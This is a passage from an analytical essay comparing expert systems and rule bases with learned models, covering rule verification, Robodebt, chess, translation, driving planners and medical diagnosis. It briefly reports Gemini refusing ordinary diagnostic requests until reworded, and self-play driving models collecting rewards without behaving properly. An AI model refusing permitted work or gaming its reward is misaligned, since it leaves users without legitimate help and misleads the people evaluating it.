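The ONCOCIN checker also checked rules only within a table, so it missed faults that arise across a chain of rules. KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, worked out the smallest sets of findings that would lead to each conclusion, however many rules that took. If the findings for two incompatible conclusions could occur together, the tool reported a possible contradiction. Preece reports that checking 570 rules this way took 10 hours of computing time and generated 35,000 sets of findings.

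In the worst case, there would be too many sets of findings to check. Each finding can be present, absent or irrelevant, so *n* findings allow 3ⁿ sets, or about 847 billion for 25 findings. Ginsberg argued that this would rarely happen, because somebody would have to write rules that distinguished all those cases. Boeing later ran a version of the tool on seven of its systems, and none came near the worst case, although the checks still took a lot of computation.

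Logic solvers do better by not listing the combinations. A programmer asks the solver whether Rules C and E could both fire for any patient. Because both rules need low blood counts, the solver can discard the six combinations with normal counts without checking them individually. Modern solvers often succeed on industrial problems with many thousands of yes/no variables, though no known method is fast on every problem.

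A restricted rule language can prevent some faults. Some decision-table formats allow only one row to match any case, so an editing program can reject an overlapping row when the author enters it. Programs in Datalog, a language for rules about a fixed set of named things, always stop. But such restrictions limit what people can write, which is what Lenat and Marcus meant by "baby-talk". A rule language with unlimited arithmetic and memory is as powerful as a general programming language, and no program can decide in every case whether a program written in it will stop.

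None of these checks can detect a condition that the author forgot altogether. If nobody had thought about kidneys, the dose table would have had four cells, and it would have looked complete with a rule in each. Preece calls this a fundamental limitation of all such checkers, since they examine only the rules and not the world the rules describe.

### How many errors the checkers caught

The evidence on how well these programs work is old and rather limited. Preece, in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, found only five studies. In several of them, researchers planted errors in a rule base and counted how many each method found.

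At the University of Minnesota, a basic checker that compared rules in pairs found 38% of the errors planted in a system's specification, 27% of those planted in its design and 19% of those planted in its code. Testing the system against its requirements found 75%, 92% and 62% respectively. The comparison favors testing because the system had only 41 rules and, unlike most real systems, was small enough to test exhaustively.

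Results were better in a study for the American nuclear regulator. People using a checking tool found 59% of the planted errors, almost twice as many as people reading the rules unaided, and did so in less time with fewer false alarms. The figure rose to 69% with a more advanced tool, but the researchers had only simulated that tool. In a French study of a 207-rule system for diagnosing aerospace faults, three tools together found at least 61% of the errors. The tools mostly found different errors, which is a good reason to use more than one.

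Checking tools found many anomalies in real systems. A checker called COVER reported 40 conflicts and 17 gaps in DISPLAN, a health-care planning system for the British health service with 405 rules or similar items. Preece and Shinghal's *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* lists DISPLAN as in operational use at the time. Not all of these anomalies were errors, but COVER found genuine and potentially serious faults in every system in the study. The simplest checks, such as those for values that no rule can produce, found the largest share of faults.

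On these figures, a rule base could pass a checker and still contain about 30% to 80% of its original errors. Current solvers would surely be faster and could follow longer chains, but I do not expect speed alone to catch the remaining errors, since many of them cause no contradiction.

### Rules that are right one at a time

Some errors appear only when rules run together. Suppose a shop has two reasonable rules: take 10% off an order over £100, and take £15 off a new customer's order. A new customer orders £110 of goods. If the percentage rule fires first, the price falls to £99 and then to £84. If the £15 rule fires first, the price falls to £95 and stays there, because the order is no longer over £100.

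When several rules match, the engine needs a policy for choosing among them, which programmers call conflict resolution. It can take the rule listed first, for example, or the one with the most conditions. Suppose one rule gives every patient 100 mg and another gives patients with kidney disease 50 mg. An engine that picks the rule with more conditions gives patients with kidney disease the correct dose. But if a hospital moves the same rules, unchanged, to an engine that takes the first match, and the general rule is listed first, those patients get double the correct dose. For this reason, Preece and colleagues want a checker to warn about subsumed rules even when the author included them on purpose.

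Uncertainty makes the joint effects of rules even harder to check, as Heckerman's burglar alarm example showed. ONCOCIN had no certainty factors, and the definitions Preece and colleagues give exclude them. The best-developed checks were therefore for rule bases without certainty factors, unlike MYCIN's. EVA, a Lockheed tool, could at least detect that a system might conclude both that a risk was high (80%) and that it was low (90%).

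Most checkers treat rules as timeless statements of logic, but many expert systems run more like ordinary programs, with each rule changing the facts that later rules use. Researchers have tried to prove that such a system can never reach a forbidden state. Preece reports that by the mid-1990s nearly all the successes were on toy problems, such as noughts and crosses or packing a supermarket bag, and even those took a lot of effort. Specifying exactly what the system was supposed to do was also a serious difficulty. A proof covers only the code that somebody checks. Remote Agent, a NASA program for controlling a spacecraft, hung in flight in 1999 because of a fault in a part that nobody had verified.

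### Robodebt

A rule base can pass every check described so far and still be wrong, because those checks only compare rules with one another or with a specification. Even a correct rule can fail if its surroundings change, as when changes elsewhere in a computer system silently stopped hospital alerts. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the central rule itself was false.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes a plan by the Department of Human Services to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The government proposed it as a budget measure in 2015 and began a pilot that April.

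Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. According to Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, recipients reported their income every fortnight, and the payment fell once their income passed a threshold. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that under Robodebt, the department took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly reports. This amounts to the rule that if a person's average fortnightly income is higher than the income they reported, they were overpaid.

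A simplified example shows how that creates a false debt. A woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight from July to December and claims no benefit. From January to June she studies, earns nothing, truthfully reports no income and receives a benefit of A$400 a fortnight. In this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight.

1. Her income for the year is 13 × A$1,500 = A$19,500.
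2. Divided by 26, that is A$750 a fortnight.
3. On A$750, her benefit would have been lower by half of A$350, or A$175.
4. Over the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, the "overpayment" comes to 13 × A$175 = A$2,275.

She owes nothing. Suppose a man had no job from July to December, then secretly worked from January to June for the same pay while claiming the benefit. He was entitled to none of the benefit for those six months and owes 13 × A$400 = A$5,200. His income for the year is also A$19,500, so averaging gives him a debt of A$2,275 too. The two cases can't be distinguished from the annual total alone.

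The woman's case is close to a real one. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes a student who had worked full-time for half the year and whose earnings the department averaged over the whole year. The same article cites official 2014 figures showing that pay varied from one pay period to the next for about 53% of casual workers.

The averaging rule has no logical flaws. It covers every case without contradicting itself or looping, and it always gives the same output for the same input. A program could have printed a complete trace for every false debt, with correct arithmetic on every line.

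The University of Sydney's *Unraveling robodebt* (2023) counts 794,000 false and unlawful debts, worth A$1.751 billion, against about 526,000 people. *Accountability and justice* gives an earlier count of about 433,000 people and A$1.73 billion, and estimates that the government pursued about 381,000 of those people, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the robodebt scheme was linked to suicides.

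Robodebt also lost money. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says the scheme was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years. It lists costs including A$971 million across government agencies, A$1.2 billion to settle the debts and A$112 million in compensation.

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) records heavy criticism of the Robodebt scheme by the end of 2016, but the government went on using averaged income as sufficient proof of a debt until November 2019, more than four and a half years after the pilot began. In 2020 it reduced the debts to zero, settled a class action and apologised. The commission found that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and not complied with the law on calculating income. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology"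 in a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

Robodebt barely counts as an expert system, and officials who ignored warnings deserve more blame than the software. But it is a difficult case for the view that readable rules make a system trustworthy. Anybody could read the rule, and many people did and explained what was wrong with it, but this did not make anyone in charge stop the scheme. Being able to read the rule probably still made the scheme easier to challenge than an opaque risk score would have been.

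Checking the averaged debts against payslips would have taken little work. Even if only one debt in ten had been false, a random sample of 50 would have had a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, of including at least one false debt.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address this gap between a working program and a justified one. When government automates decisions, the commission wants it to open the business rules and algorithms to independent experts, explain the process in plain language, and give people a clear way to seek review. The commission also wants proposals for new policies to state whether they need a change in the law and to include any legal advice on that question, which a rule checker could not supply.

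### What can be proved about a neural network

Neural networks are harder to verify than rule bases, but people can prove some things about them. A typical unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit computes 2*x* − *y*, where *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. A verification program carries such ranges through the network layer by layer. If a network classifies pictures and its lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for anything else, no change to the picture within the input ranges can alter the answer.

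The ranges are overestimates and tend to widen with each layer, so a program often fails to prove true statements. It can narrow the ranges by treating each unit's "positive" and "zero" cases separately, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The dose table has the same problem, and solvers handle both in much the same way, by discarding large groups of combinations at once.

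In 2017, researchers used a solver to prove properties of small networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with five inputs and 300 units. One property was that the network never advises that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. By 2025 and 2026, verification tools could handle much larger image-recognition networks, but typically only for very small changes to one picture at a time. Such a proof would not cover the ink marks that misled the melanoma program unless somebody had described ink marks mathematically. Nobody has proved anything like "never recommends a dangerous dose" for a large language model answering questions in ordinary English.

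A small rule base is clearly easier to verify than a neural network, since a program can check every kind of patient in the dose table and report the gaps in words a physician understands. Part of this advantage comes from giving the rules an easier task. To prove that a network reads scans correctly, somebody would first have to define a tumour in terms of pixel values, and nobody knows how. An expert system avoids this problem by having a radiologist look at the scan and type in "tumour", so the checker does not verify the hardest judgement.

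## How much performance rules give up

A rule base can pass every check and still perform worse than a learned model. The performance loss is the accuracy, coverage (the share of cases for which a system gives any answer) or speed that rules give up compared with the best learned model on the same task. This loss is easy to misjudge, because a rule base often answers the easier cases and leaves the rest to someone else.

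### Errors and referrals

In an invented example, an insurer has 1,000 claims to approve or refuse. Its rule base answers 600 of them, gets 99% of those right, and refers the other 400 to a clerk. A learned model answers all 1,000 and gets 93% right.

The rules make 6 errors and the model makes 70, so the rules avoid 64 errors but require 400 referrals. The rules are therefore cheaper if the average error costs more than 400 / 64 = 6.25 times as much as a referral. If a clerk's review costs £10, for example, the rules are cheaper when the average error costs more than £62.50.

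This calculation assumes that the clerk is always right. If the clerk gets 5% of the referred claims wrong, that adds 20 errors. The rules then avoid only 44 errors, and the break-even point rises to about 9.1 referrals.

A bigger problem is that only the rule base could refer hard claims instead of answering them. Most learned models can give a confidence score with each answer, so the insurer could also refer the 400 claims about which the model is least confident. Both systems would then answer 600. The model would get 42 of its 600 wrong (7%) if the confidence scores were unrelated to its errors, and none if the scores were perfect, because all 70 of its errors would be among the referred claims. The model would match the rule base if 64 of the 70 errors were among them.

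The insurer has to test the model on new claims to find out whether this happens. It can also measure the model's error rate at any level of coverage by moving the confidence threshold. A rule base usually has a single combination of coverage and error rate, which changes only when somebody edits the rules.

Standard tests of chess, translation and driving programs avoid this problem because every program has to handle every case. The hand-written programs in the chess and driving tests rely more on formulas and search than on if-then rules, so they are not expert systems in the strict sense. But people wrote down the knowledge these programs use, so the tests still give some idea of how much performance is lost by relying on hand-written knowledge.

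### Chess

Stockfish, a free chess program, allows an unusually clean comparison between a hand-written formula and a neural network. The program looks ahead through possible moves and scores each resulting position. Until 2020, it calculated the score with a hand-written formula based on chess concepts. Experts had chosen the concepts, and volunteers had tuned the formula over many test games. The developers then added a small neural network, trained on the evaluations of millions of positions, that could calculate the score instead. Because the search could use either one, the developers could compare the two inside the same program.

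Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* gives the results of two matches. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a lead of about 93 Elo points. In 40,000 games with more time and more processors, it led by about 89.

Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of *d* points predicts an average score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 93 points predicts a score of 0.63, compared with 0.5 for equal players. The hand-written version therefore took more than a third of the points, but a 93-point deficit is large between two versions of a top program.

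The developers kept the old formula unchanged for five more releases in case it could help the network. According to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, it was by then useful only in positions that one side had nearly won on material, where its speed mattered more than its inaccuracy. Removing it lowered the program's rating by about 2 Elo points in each of three tests of 100,000 games, and cut about a quarter of the code. Stockfish 16.1 used a second, smaller network for the easy positions, and the developers have since removed that network too. Stockfish 19 gains up to 44 Elo points over version 18, with a new network design and better training.

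In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, the developer of a related program complained that the removal served only people who cared about playing strength. The old formula had about a dozen factors that matched the way people think about chess, and he could turn them on or off. He called the network a black box. He also considered the old formula better than any human, so players who wanted to understand a position had lost something useful in exchange for extra strength they might never notice.

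### Translation

Rule-based translation programs look up words in a bilingual dictionary and use hand-written grammar rules to put them in the right form and order. This was once the usual way to build a translator. According to the *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021), programs that learn from translated texts have largely replaced it because they are usually more accurate and more fluent, especially when one of the languages has as much text available as English.

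Rule-based systems can still outperform neural models when translating between closely related languages. In 2021, an annual translation competition included a task from Catalan into Occitan, Italian and Romanian. *CUNI systems for WMT21* (2021), by one of the competing teams, compares neural models that the team trained on the competition's data with ready-made translators, including Apertium, a free rule-based system. The team's basic neural models beat all the ready-made translators, including Google Translate, except from Catalan into Occitan, where Apertium did better.

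Apertium scored 67.5 on BLEU for Occitan, 34 for Italian and 13.3 for Romanian. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. Scores in different languages are not strictly comparable, but a difference this large probably reflects how closely the languages resemble each other. Catalan and Occitan are similar enough that replacing words one by one often gives a good sentence. The more two languages differ in grammar and idiom, the more rules somebody has to write, and the more exceptions those rules have.

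Rules can also help when there is little text to learn from, as with Ladin, a language of the Italian Alps. *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation* (2024) describes a Ladin–Italian version of Apertium built from an existing dictionary of about 18,000 nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and pronouns. The dictionary already listed every form of every word, and Apertium had a module for Italian. The developers added translations of the 900 most common phrases in their texts. They also used back-translation, in which one system's output becomes training text for another, so rules can help a neural model learn.

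The *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* adds that neural translators can invent content when trained on too few examples, whereas a dictionary limits what a rule-based translator can do wrong. But many small languages have neither a large dictionary nor a linguist with time to write rules. The Occitan result also dates from 2021, before people widely used large language models to translate, so Apertium's lead may have disappeared.

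### Driving

In 2023, hand-written rules beat learned models at planning for self-driving cars, although most researchers expected the opposite. Planning means deciding where a car should go in the next few seconds once the system knows where everything is. nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, gives each planner a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users. The planner drives through 15-second scenes, each scored from 0 to 100 for safety, progress, comfort and obeying the speed limit. A serious failure, such as causing a collision with another vehicle, usually reduces the scene's score to zero.

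Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, started with a formula for following another car that was more than 20 years old, the Intelligent Driver Model. It sets the car's acceleration to

*a* × (1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²),

where *a* is the greatest acceleration allowed, *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ is its target speed, *s* is the gap to the car in front and *s*\* is a safety margin. The exponent δ controls how sharply the car eases off as it nears its target speed.

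Anyone can work out from the formula what a car will do and why. For example, suppose a car is driving at half its target speed, with *a* = 1 m/s², δ = 4 and a margin of 20 metres. With a gap of 40 metres, its acceleration is 1 − 0.06 − 0.25 = 0.69 m/s². At 20 metres, it slows down very gently. At 10 metres, the last term becomes 4 and the car brakes at about 3 m/s².

On a set of 1,118 scenes called Val14, this formula alone scored 77 when the other cars could react and 76 when they repeated their recorded movements. The best of three published learned planners scored 72 and 73. Dauner and colleagues then built a stronger planner, PDM-Closed, on top of the formula:

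1. It runs the formula with five target speeds and three positions in the lane, which gives 15 possible paths.
2. It predicts where everyone else will be by assuming that they keep their present speed and direction.
3. It simulates each path for four seconds and scores it for safety, progress and comfort.
4. It follows the best path, or brakes hard if even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds.

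PDM-Closed scored 92 with reactive traffic and 93 with recorded traffic. Replaying what the human driver had done scored 94 with recorded traffic.

The learned planners did badly partly because their developers had trained them to predict what a human driver would do, which is a different skill from driving. A small network that Dauner and colleagues trained was the best at prediction but scored only 54 and 50 at driving, because its small errors accumulated until the car left the road. PDM-Closed drove well although it was poor at prediction. The winning entry in the 2023 nuPlan competition combined rules with a learned model, but mainly because the competition also scored prediction. The learned model adjusted only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator never used for steering.

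Developers of learned planners then turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises in simulation and learns from rewards instead of copying people. *CarPlanner* (2025) reports beating PDM-Closed by 4 points on a related test with recorded traffic, but scoring slightly lower than it with reactive traffic. *CaRL* (2025) came close to PDM-Closed on Val14, scoring 91.3 with recorded traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic. Gigaflow, which learned by driving among copies of itself, beat PDM-Closed the same year.

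*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly higher score than Gigaflow's, also from a model that learned without copying human driving. It also includes tests on InterPlan, a set of 80 rarer scenes with construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines PDM-Closed with FlowDrive*, a learned planner that already had some hand-written processing added. The scores below are for reactive traffic.

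| Planner | How it works | Val14 (ordinary scenes) | InterPlan (rare scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Hand-written | 77.3 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92.1 | 42 |
| PDM-Closed extended, 15 paths | Hand-written | 92.3 | 42.0 |
| PDM-Closed extended, 60 paths | Hand-written | 91.6 | 63.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned by imitation | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| CaRL | Learned by practice | 90.6 | Not reported |
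| Gigaflow | Learned by practice | 93.8 | Not reported |
| TerraZero | Learned by practice | 94.2 | 70.9 |
| Mosaic | Combined | 94.2 | 54.1 |

In ordinary scenes, hand-written planning now scores about two points lower than the best learned planner. That is a small loss for a planner whose every decision an engineer can reconstruct. In rare scenes, the gap is about 7 points if somebody has tuned the rules for them and 29 if nobody has. PDM-Closed had no instructions for changing lanes, so it unsurprisingly struggled with a blocked road. But learning doesn't guarantee good results in rare scenes either. FlowDrive, a learned planner, did worse there than PDM-Closed.

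TerraZero's InterPlan result should be treated with some caution. The model was trained on randomly generated construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalkers, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the test scenes resemble its training scenes. The figures also come from Applied Intuition, the company that developed the model.

### Can a driving score be trusted?

Part of the rules' early success may have come from the simulator. nuPlan's reactive traffic uses the Intelligent Driver Model, so PDM-Closed drove among cars that followed the same kind of formula as it did. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found these cars rigid and often uncooperative at junctions, and replaced them with learned traffic that behaved more like real drivers. It reports that learned planners' advantages in complicated scenes then became clearer.

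PDM-Closed also had an advantage on the benchmark because it chose its paths with a scoring formula closely modelled on the benchmark's own. Learned planners can have the same advantage when their developers use the benchmark score as a reward.

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, tested how far such scores can go wrong, using a related benchmark whose main score ignores whether a car is on the correct side of the road. They shifted each of 42 safe paths sideways into an oncoming lane, keeping the speed the same. The shifted cars drove an average of 8.8 metres in the wrong direction, but their scores changed by only about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

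Some trained models had drifted the same way. Reinforcement learning raised one planner's score from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner improved on both measures, so the drop in compliance is not inevitable. Still, a two-point difference between a hand-written planner and a learned one is weak evidence of which is safer on a real road.

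Learned planners can also break rules that are easy to write down. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes models trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using ideas from Gigaflow. They usually turned from the correct lane and got through junctions without collisions, but they ignored stop signs, collected rewards at traffic lights without behaving properly, and relied too much on other drivers to give way. They also fell short of Gigaflow's results on two other benchmarks, so those results are not easy to reproduce.

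Le Large and colleagues tested a hand-written check that supplements a learned planner instead of replacing it. Their system rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds, then picks the better of the remaining paths, or brakes if none is left. Adding the check reduced the number of collisions the combined system caused in 1,118 scenes from 40 to 16, and they judged that no planner could have avoided 10 of the 16.

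Choosing between planners raised the driving score but didn't prevent further collisions. In the scenes with crashed cars, each planner alone scored zero and the combination scored 29.8. Combining the planners took some extra computing time. It closed the gap with the best learned planner on Val14 but left a gap of about 17 points on InterPlan.

### Predictions from tables

Much of the evidence that readable rules don't reduce performance comes from tables, in which each row is a person or case and each column is a named fact such as age. Rudin's best-known example is the three-rule list that predicts whether somebody will be arrested again. CORELS, the algorithm that found it, adds the share of cases a list gets wrong to a fixed penalty for each rule, and looks for the list with the lowest total. If the penalty is 0.01, adding a rule lowers the total only if it reduces the error rate by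 more than one percentage point. The algorithm can also prove that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower total.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) concludes that COMPAS's proprietary questionnaire did not make its predictions more accurate than those of readable models. The paper's rule lists also gave similar results to COMPAS for both black and white defendants, so using a readable model did not remove the racial differences in errors.

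This comparison is good evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about rules in general. It compared readable rules learned from data with COMPAS, a secret score designed by experts, and if anything the learned rules did better. It did not test whether rules written by hand by an expert could match a good learned model.

Reoffending is also very hard to predict. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College found that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS, which was right about 65% of the time. Predicting that nobody would be arrested again would have been right for about 55% of the people in that data. If the best possible model were right 68% of the time, for example, a simple one at 65% would be only three points behind. Most of the missing information is about what will happen to people after their release,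 so no model can use it to make the prediction.

Complicated models have a larger advantage on some other tabular datasets. In the pneumonia research by Caruana and his colleagues, the neural network's lead over a simple weighted formula was several times larger on one dataset than on the other. This variation is a good reason to measure how much performance is lost by using a readable model for each task. Rudin's proposal that vendors report how well readable models do on the same task would provide this measurement.

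Readable models also face stronger competitors than they used to. For years, the usual strong method for tables was to combine hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree is a readable set of rules, but nobody can follow hundreds at once. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on millions of artificial tables. Such a network can make predictions about a new table from its rows, without further training. TabPFN's developers reported in 2025 that their network beat carefully tuned tree methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Readable models had looked most competitive on small tables like these. These results don't show that a short rule list loses on any particular table, but a fair test now has to include models like TabPFN.

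### Rules that a program learns

CORELS produces rules about one person at a time. Inductive logic programming, a less common kind of machine learning, can learn rules about relationships, and these rules are closer to the ones in an expert system. The user supplies background facts *B* and examples labeled true or false. The program searches for a set of rules *H* that, together with *B*, implies all the true examples and none of the false ones.

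Suppose the background facts are that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cal's parent. The user adds one true example, that Ann is Cal's grandparent, and one false example, that Bob is Cal's grandparent.

1. The program might first try "X is Z's grandparent if X is Z's parent". This implies that Bob is Cal's grandparent, so the program rejects it.
2. It might then try "X is Z's grandparent if X is the parent of some Y, and Y is Z's parent". This implies the true example and not the false one, so the program keeps it.

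Two examples were enough because the user had already restricted the kinds of rules the program could consider. These restrictions let inductive logic programming learn from very little data, but a user who adds enough of them has almost written the rule by hand.

The learned rules have many of the advantages claimed for expert systems. People can read them and edit them one at a time. A program can check them against a written requirement by assuming that the requirement is false and looking for a contradiction, much as Cyc did to prove that the parent was smiling. In a study with 16 participants, reading learned rules helped people apply a concept that they had not worked out from examples. But changing one example from true to false can produce a completely different set of rules.

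Inductive logic programming performs worse than neural networks on nearly every task, including chemistry and protein structure prediction, where it once did well. Some of the gap may be due to a lack of effort, since the field has had only a hundred or so active researchers, fewer than work at a single large AI laboratory. But the method also requires data already converted into named facts, so it can't learn directly from photographs or recordings. Systems that combine it with neural networks can, but they tend to lose the readability that made it attractive.

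Evidence that readable machine-learning models perform well may not apply to expert systems. A learning algorithm can test huge numbers of candidate rules against past records and keep the ones that work. An expert writes rules from experience, which may not include the best predictor, and rarely finds out how accurate each rule is. However, learned rules can include mistakes, such as the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

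### Where the loss is large

The loss is usually large when the input is a raw signal, such as an image or a sound, because nobody can write good rules for raw pixels or audio. Driving rules did well on nuPlan only because the simulator had already turned the street into a list of named objects with exact positions. A real car has to produce that list from cameras and other sensors, usually with a learned model. The two-point loss therefore applies to a system in which only the planning is hand-written.

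Named variables are not enough, however. A chess program has the exact position of every piece, and the rules of chess don't change, but the hand-written evaluation still lost by about 90 points because judgements about a position have so many exceptions. An extra pawn is usually an advantage, but not if taking it exposes the king, unless the opponent has no pieces left to attack with. A network can learn thousands of such exceptions from examples. Translation between Catalan and Occitan involves fewer exceptions, and rules did much better there.

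How well rules and learned models adapt to a change depends partly on whether it is announced. If a government raises a tax threshold, somebody can edit the rule before the change takes effect, while a model trained on last year's decisions will keep using the old threshold until it gets new data or a correction. A new kind of insurance fraud comes unannounced. A learned model may pick it up when its developer retrains it on recent claims, but an expert has to notice it before writing a rule. Neither method copes well with situations its developers left out, as the InterPlan scores of PDM-Closed and FlowDrive suggest.

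Performance should drop very little when rules are used to calculate a pension from a written law, and a great deal when they are used to transcribe speech. The loss is harder to predict for medical diagnosis because it uses both named variables, such as laboratory results, and raw signals, such as scans, and because the rules for most diseases have many exceptions.

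## Rules against learned models in medical diagnosis

Researchers have tested expert systems on real patients' cases since the early 1970s, and have recently compared some of them with large language models on the same cases. Diagnosis is harder to score than chess because specialists disagree about the right answer, and because a program's correct diagnosis may be due in large part to the person who entered the symptoms.

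### MYCIN and the meningitis cases

Disagreement among specialists made MYCIN hard to evaluate from the start. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the project's book, describes two early tests in which specialists reviewed the program's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood. Both times they approved of about 75% of it. That seemed low for an expert program, but nobody knew how much of a human specialist's advice other specialists would approve. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, and there were signs that this made them stricter.

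A third test dealt with both problems. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) used ten past patients with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose difficult and varied cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a medical student each chose drugs for every patient based on a written summary. The treatments the patients had actually received made up a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

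Each prescriber received 80 ratings. The judges found MYCIN's choice acceptable in 65% of them, compared with 62.5% for the best Stanford specialist and an average of 55.5% for the five specialists. The treatment patients actually received was rated acceptable 57.5% of the time, the resident's choice 45% and the student's 30%. In every case where drugs could help, MYCIN chose drugs that would have worked against the organism responsible, while two of the five specialists missed one such case each.

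A lead of two ratings out of 80, on only ten patients, is too small to show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist. The result does show that MYCIN was about as good as specialists at this task, and that its earlier score of 75% was respectable, since a much higher score was hardly possible when the judges disagreed so much. MYCIN failed to get majority approval in three cases, and each time it had prescribed penicillin alone when at least half the judges wanted two drugs. The test also measured the choice of drugs, which is easier to get right than the diagnosis.

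Even so, MYCIN never entered routine use. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a physician would have had to find a free terminal, log in and answer a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. The group also doubted that physicians would seek the advice, since most seemed satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics. Two of the doctors who maintained the knowledge base were leaving Stanford, and money to extend it was hard to find. *Major Lessons from This Work* adds that the group retired the knowledge base in 1978. They had always meant to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, so nobody found out whether it would have helped patients.

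In the group's survey of physicians a couple of years later, respondents rated an advice program's ability to explain its reasoning as the most important requirement. MYCIN could do this, but its makers still expected physicians to reject it because it took too long. They designed its successor, ONCOCIN, to take only five to seven minutes at the terminal and to replace a form that physicians already had to fill in by hand. The problem persisted after MYCIN, and *Computer-Based Diagnostic Expert Systems in Rheumatology* (2014) cites two groups of developers who considered data entry the most limiting factor.

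### DXplain against GPT-4 and Gemini

DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since 1984, is one of the few early diagnostic programs still in use. Its knowledge base holds profiles of more than 2,680 diseases and a vocabulary of more than 6,100 findings, such as symptoms and test results. A user enters a patient's findings, and the program ranks the diseases that could explain them.

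DXplain weighs how strongly each finding counts for or against each disease, rather than chaining if-then rules as MYCIN did. Its "quasiprobabilistic" algorithms favour common diseases when the evidence is weak. Because DXplain is not a pure rule system, its results are evidence about hand-built medical knowledge more than about rules as such.

In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) compared the expert system with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases from three academic medical centres. Definitive tests, follow-up or an autopsy had settled each diagnosis. The researchers had held the cases for more than 20 years and found no sign that they had been published, so the answers were probably not in the language models' training data. They asked each language model for at least 25 diagnoses, from most to least likely.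 Halfway through, Gemini began returning a message that it was only a language model and couldn't help, so the researchers reworded the request.

The table gives the number of the 36 cases in which each program listed the correct diagnosis. DXplain's figures are for runs in which it received all the findings.

| | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 25, with laboratory results | 26 | 23 | 21 |
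| In the top 5, with laboratory results | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| In the top 25, without laboratory results | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| In the top 5, without laboratory results | 10 | 7 | 10 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. DXplain found the diagnosis with at least one version of the input in 27 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 24. DXplain found seven diagnoses that GPT-4 missed, and GPT-4 found four that DXplain missed. If each of those 11 cases were equally likely to favor either system, a split at least that uneven would happen about 55% of the time. Against Gemini the split was nine to four, which would happen about 27% of the time.

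Mass General Brigham, the hospital's parent organisation, titled its announcement *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*, but in the text it described DXplain as doing "somewhat better" and acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant. A more cautious reading is that in early 2024, a 40-year-old program built by hand and two chatbots not designed for medicine performed about equally on hard cases.

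### Who read the case?

The language models were given the case as written, but DXplain accepts only findings entered in its own vocabulary. Six physicians therefore marked the findings in the cases, three physicians to each case, and the researchers kept those that at least two of the three had marked. Feldman and Hoffer then translated each finding into DXplain's vocabulary without knowing the diagnosis. They were unusually well qualified, since Hoffer helped to write the 1987 paper that introduced the program. DXplain's score therefore depends partly on the work of these eight physicians.

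In a sample of cases, the three physicians mostly agreed on what the findings were, with 91% marked by all three. They agreed far less on which findings mattered for the diagnosis. Of the findings that at least one physician considered relevant, only 20% were picked by all three, and half were picked by only one.

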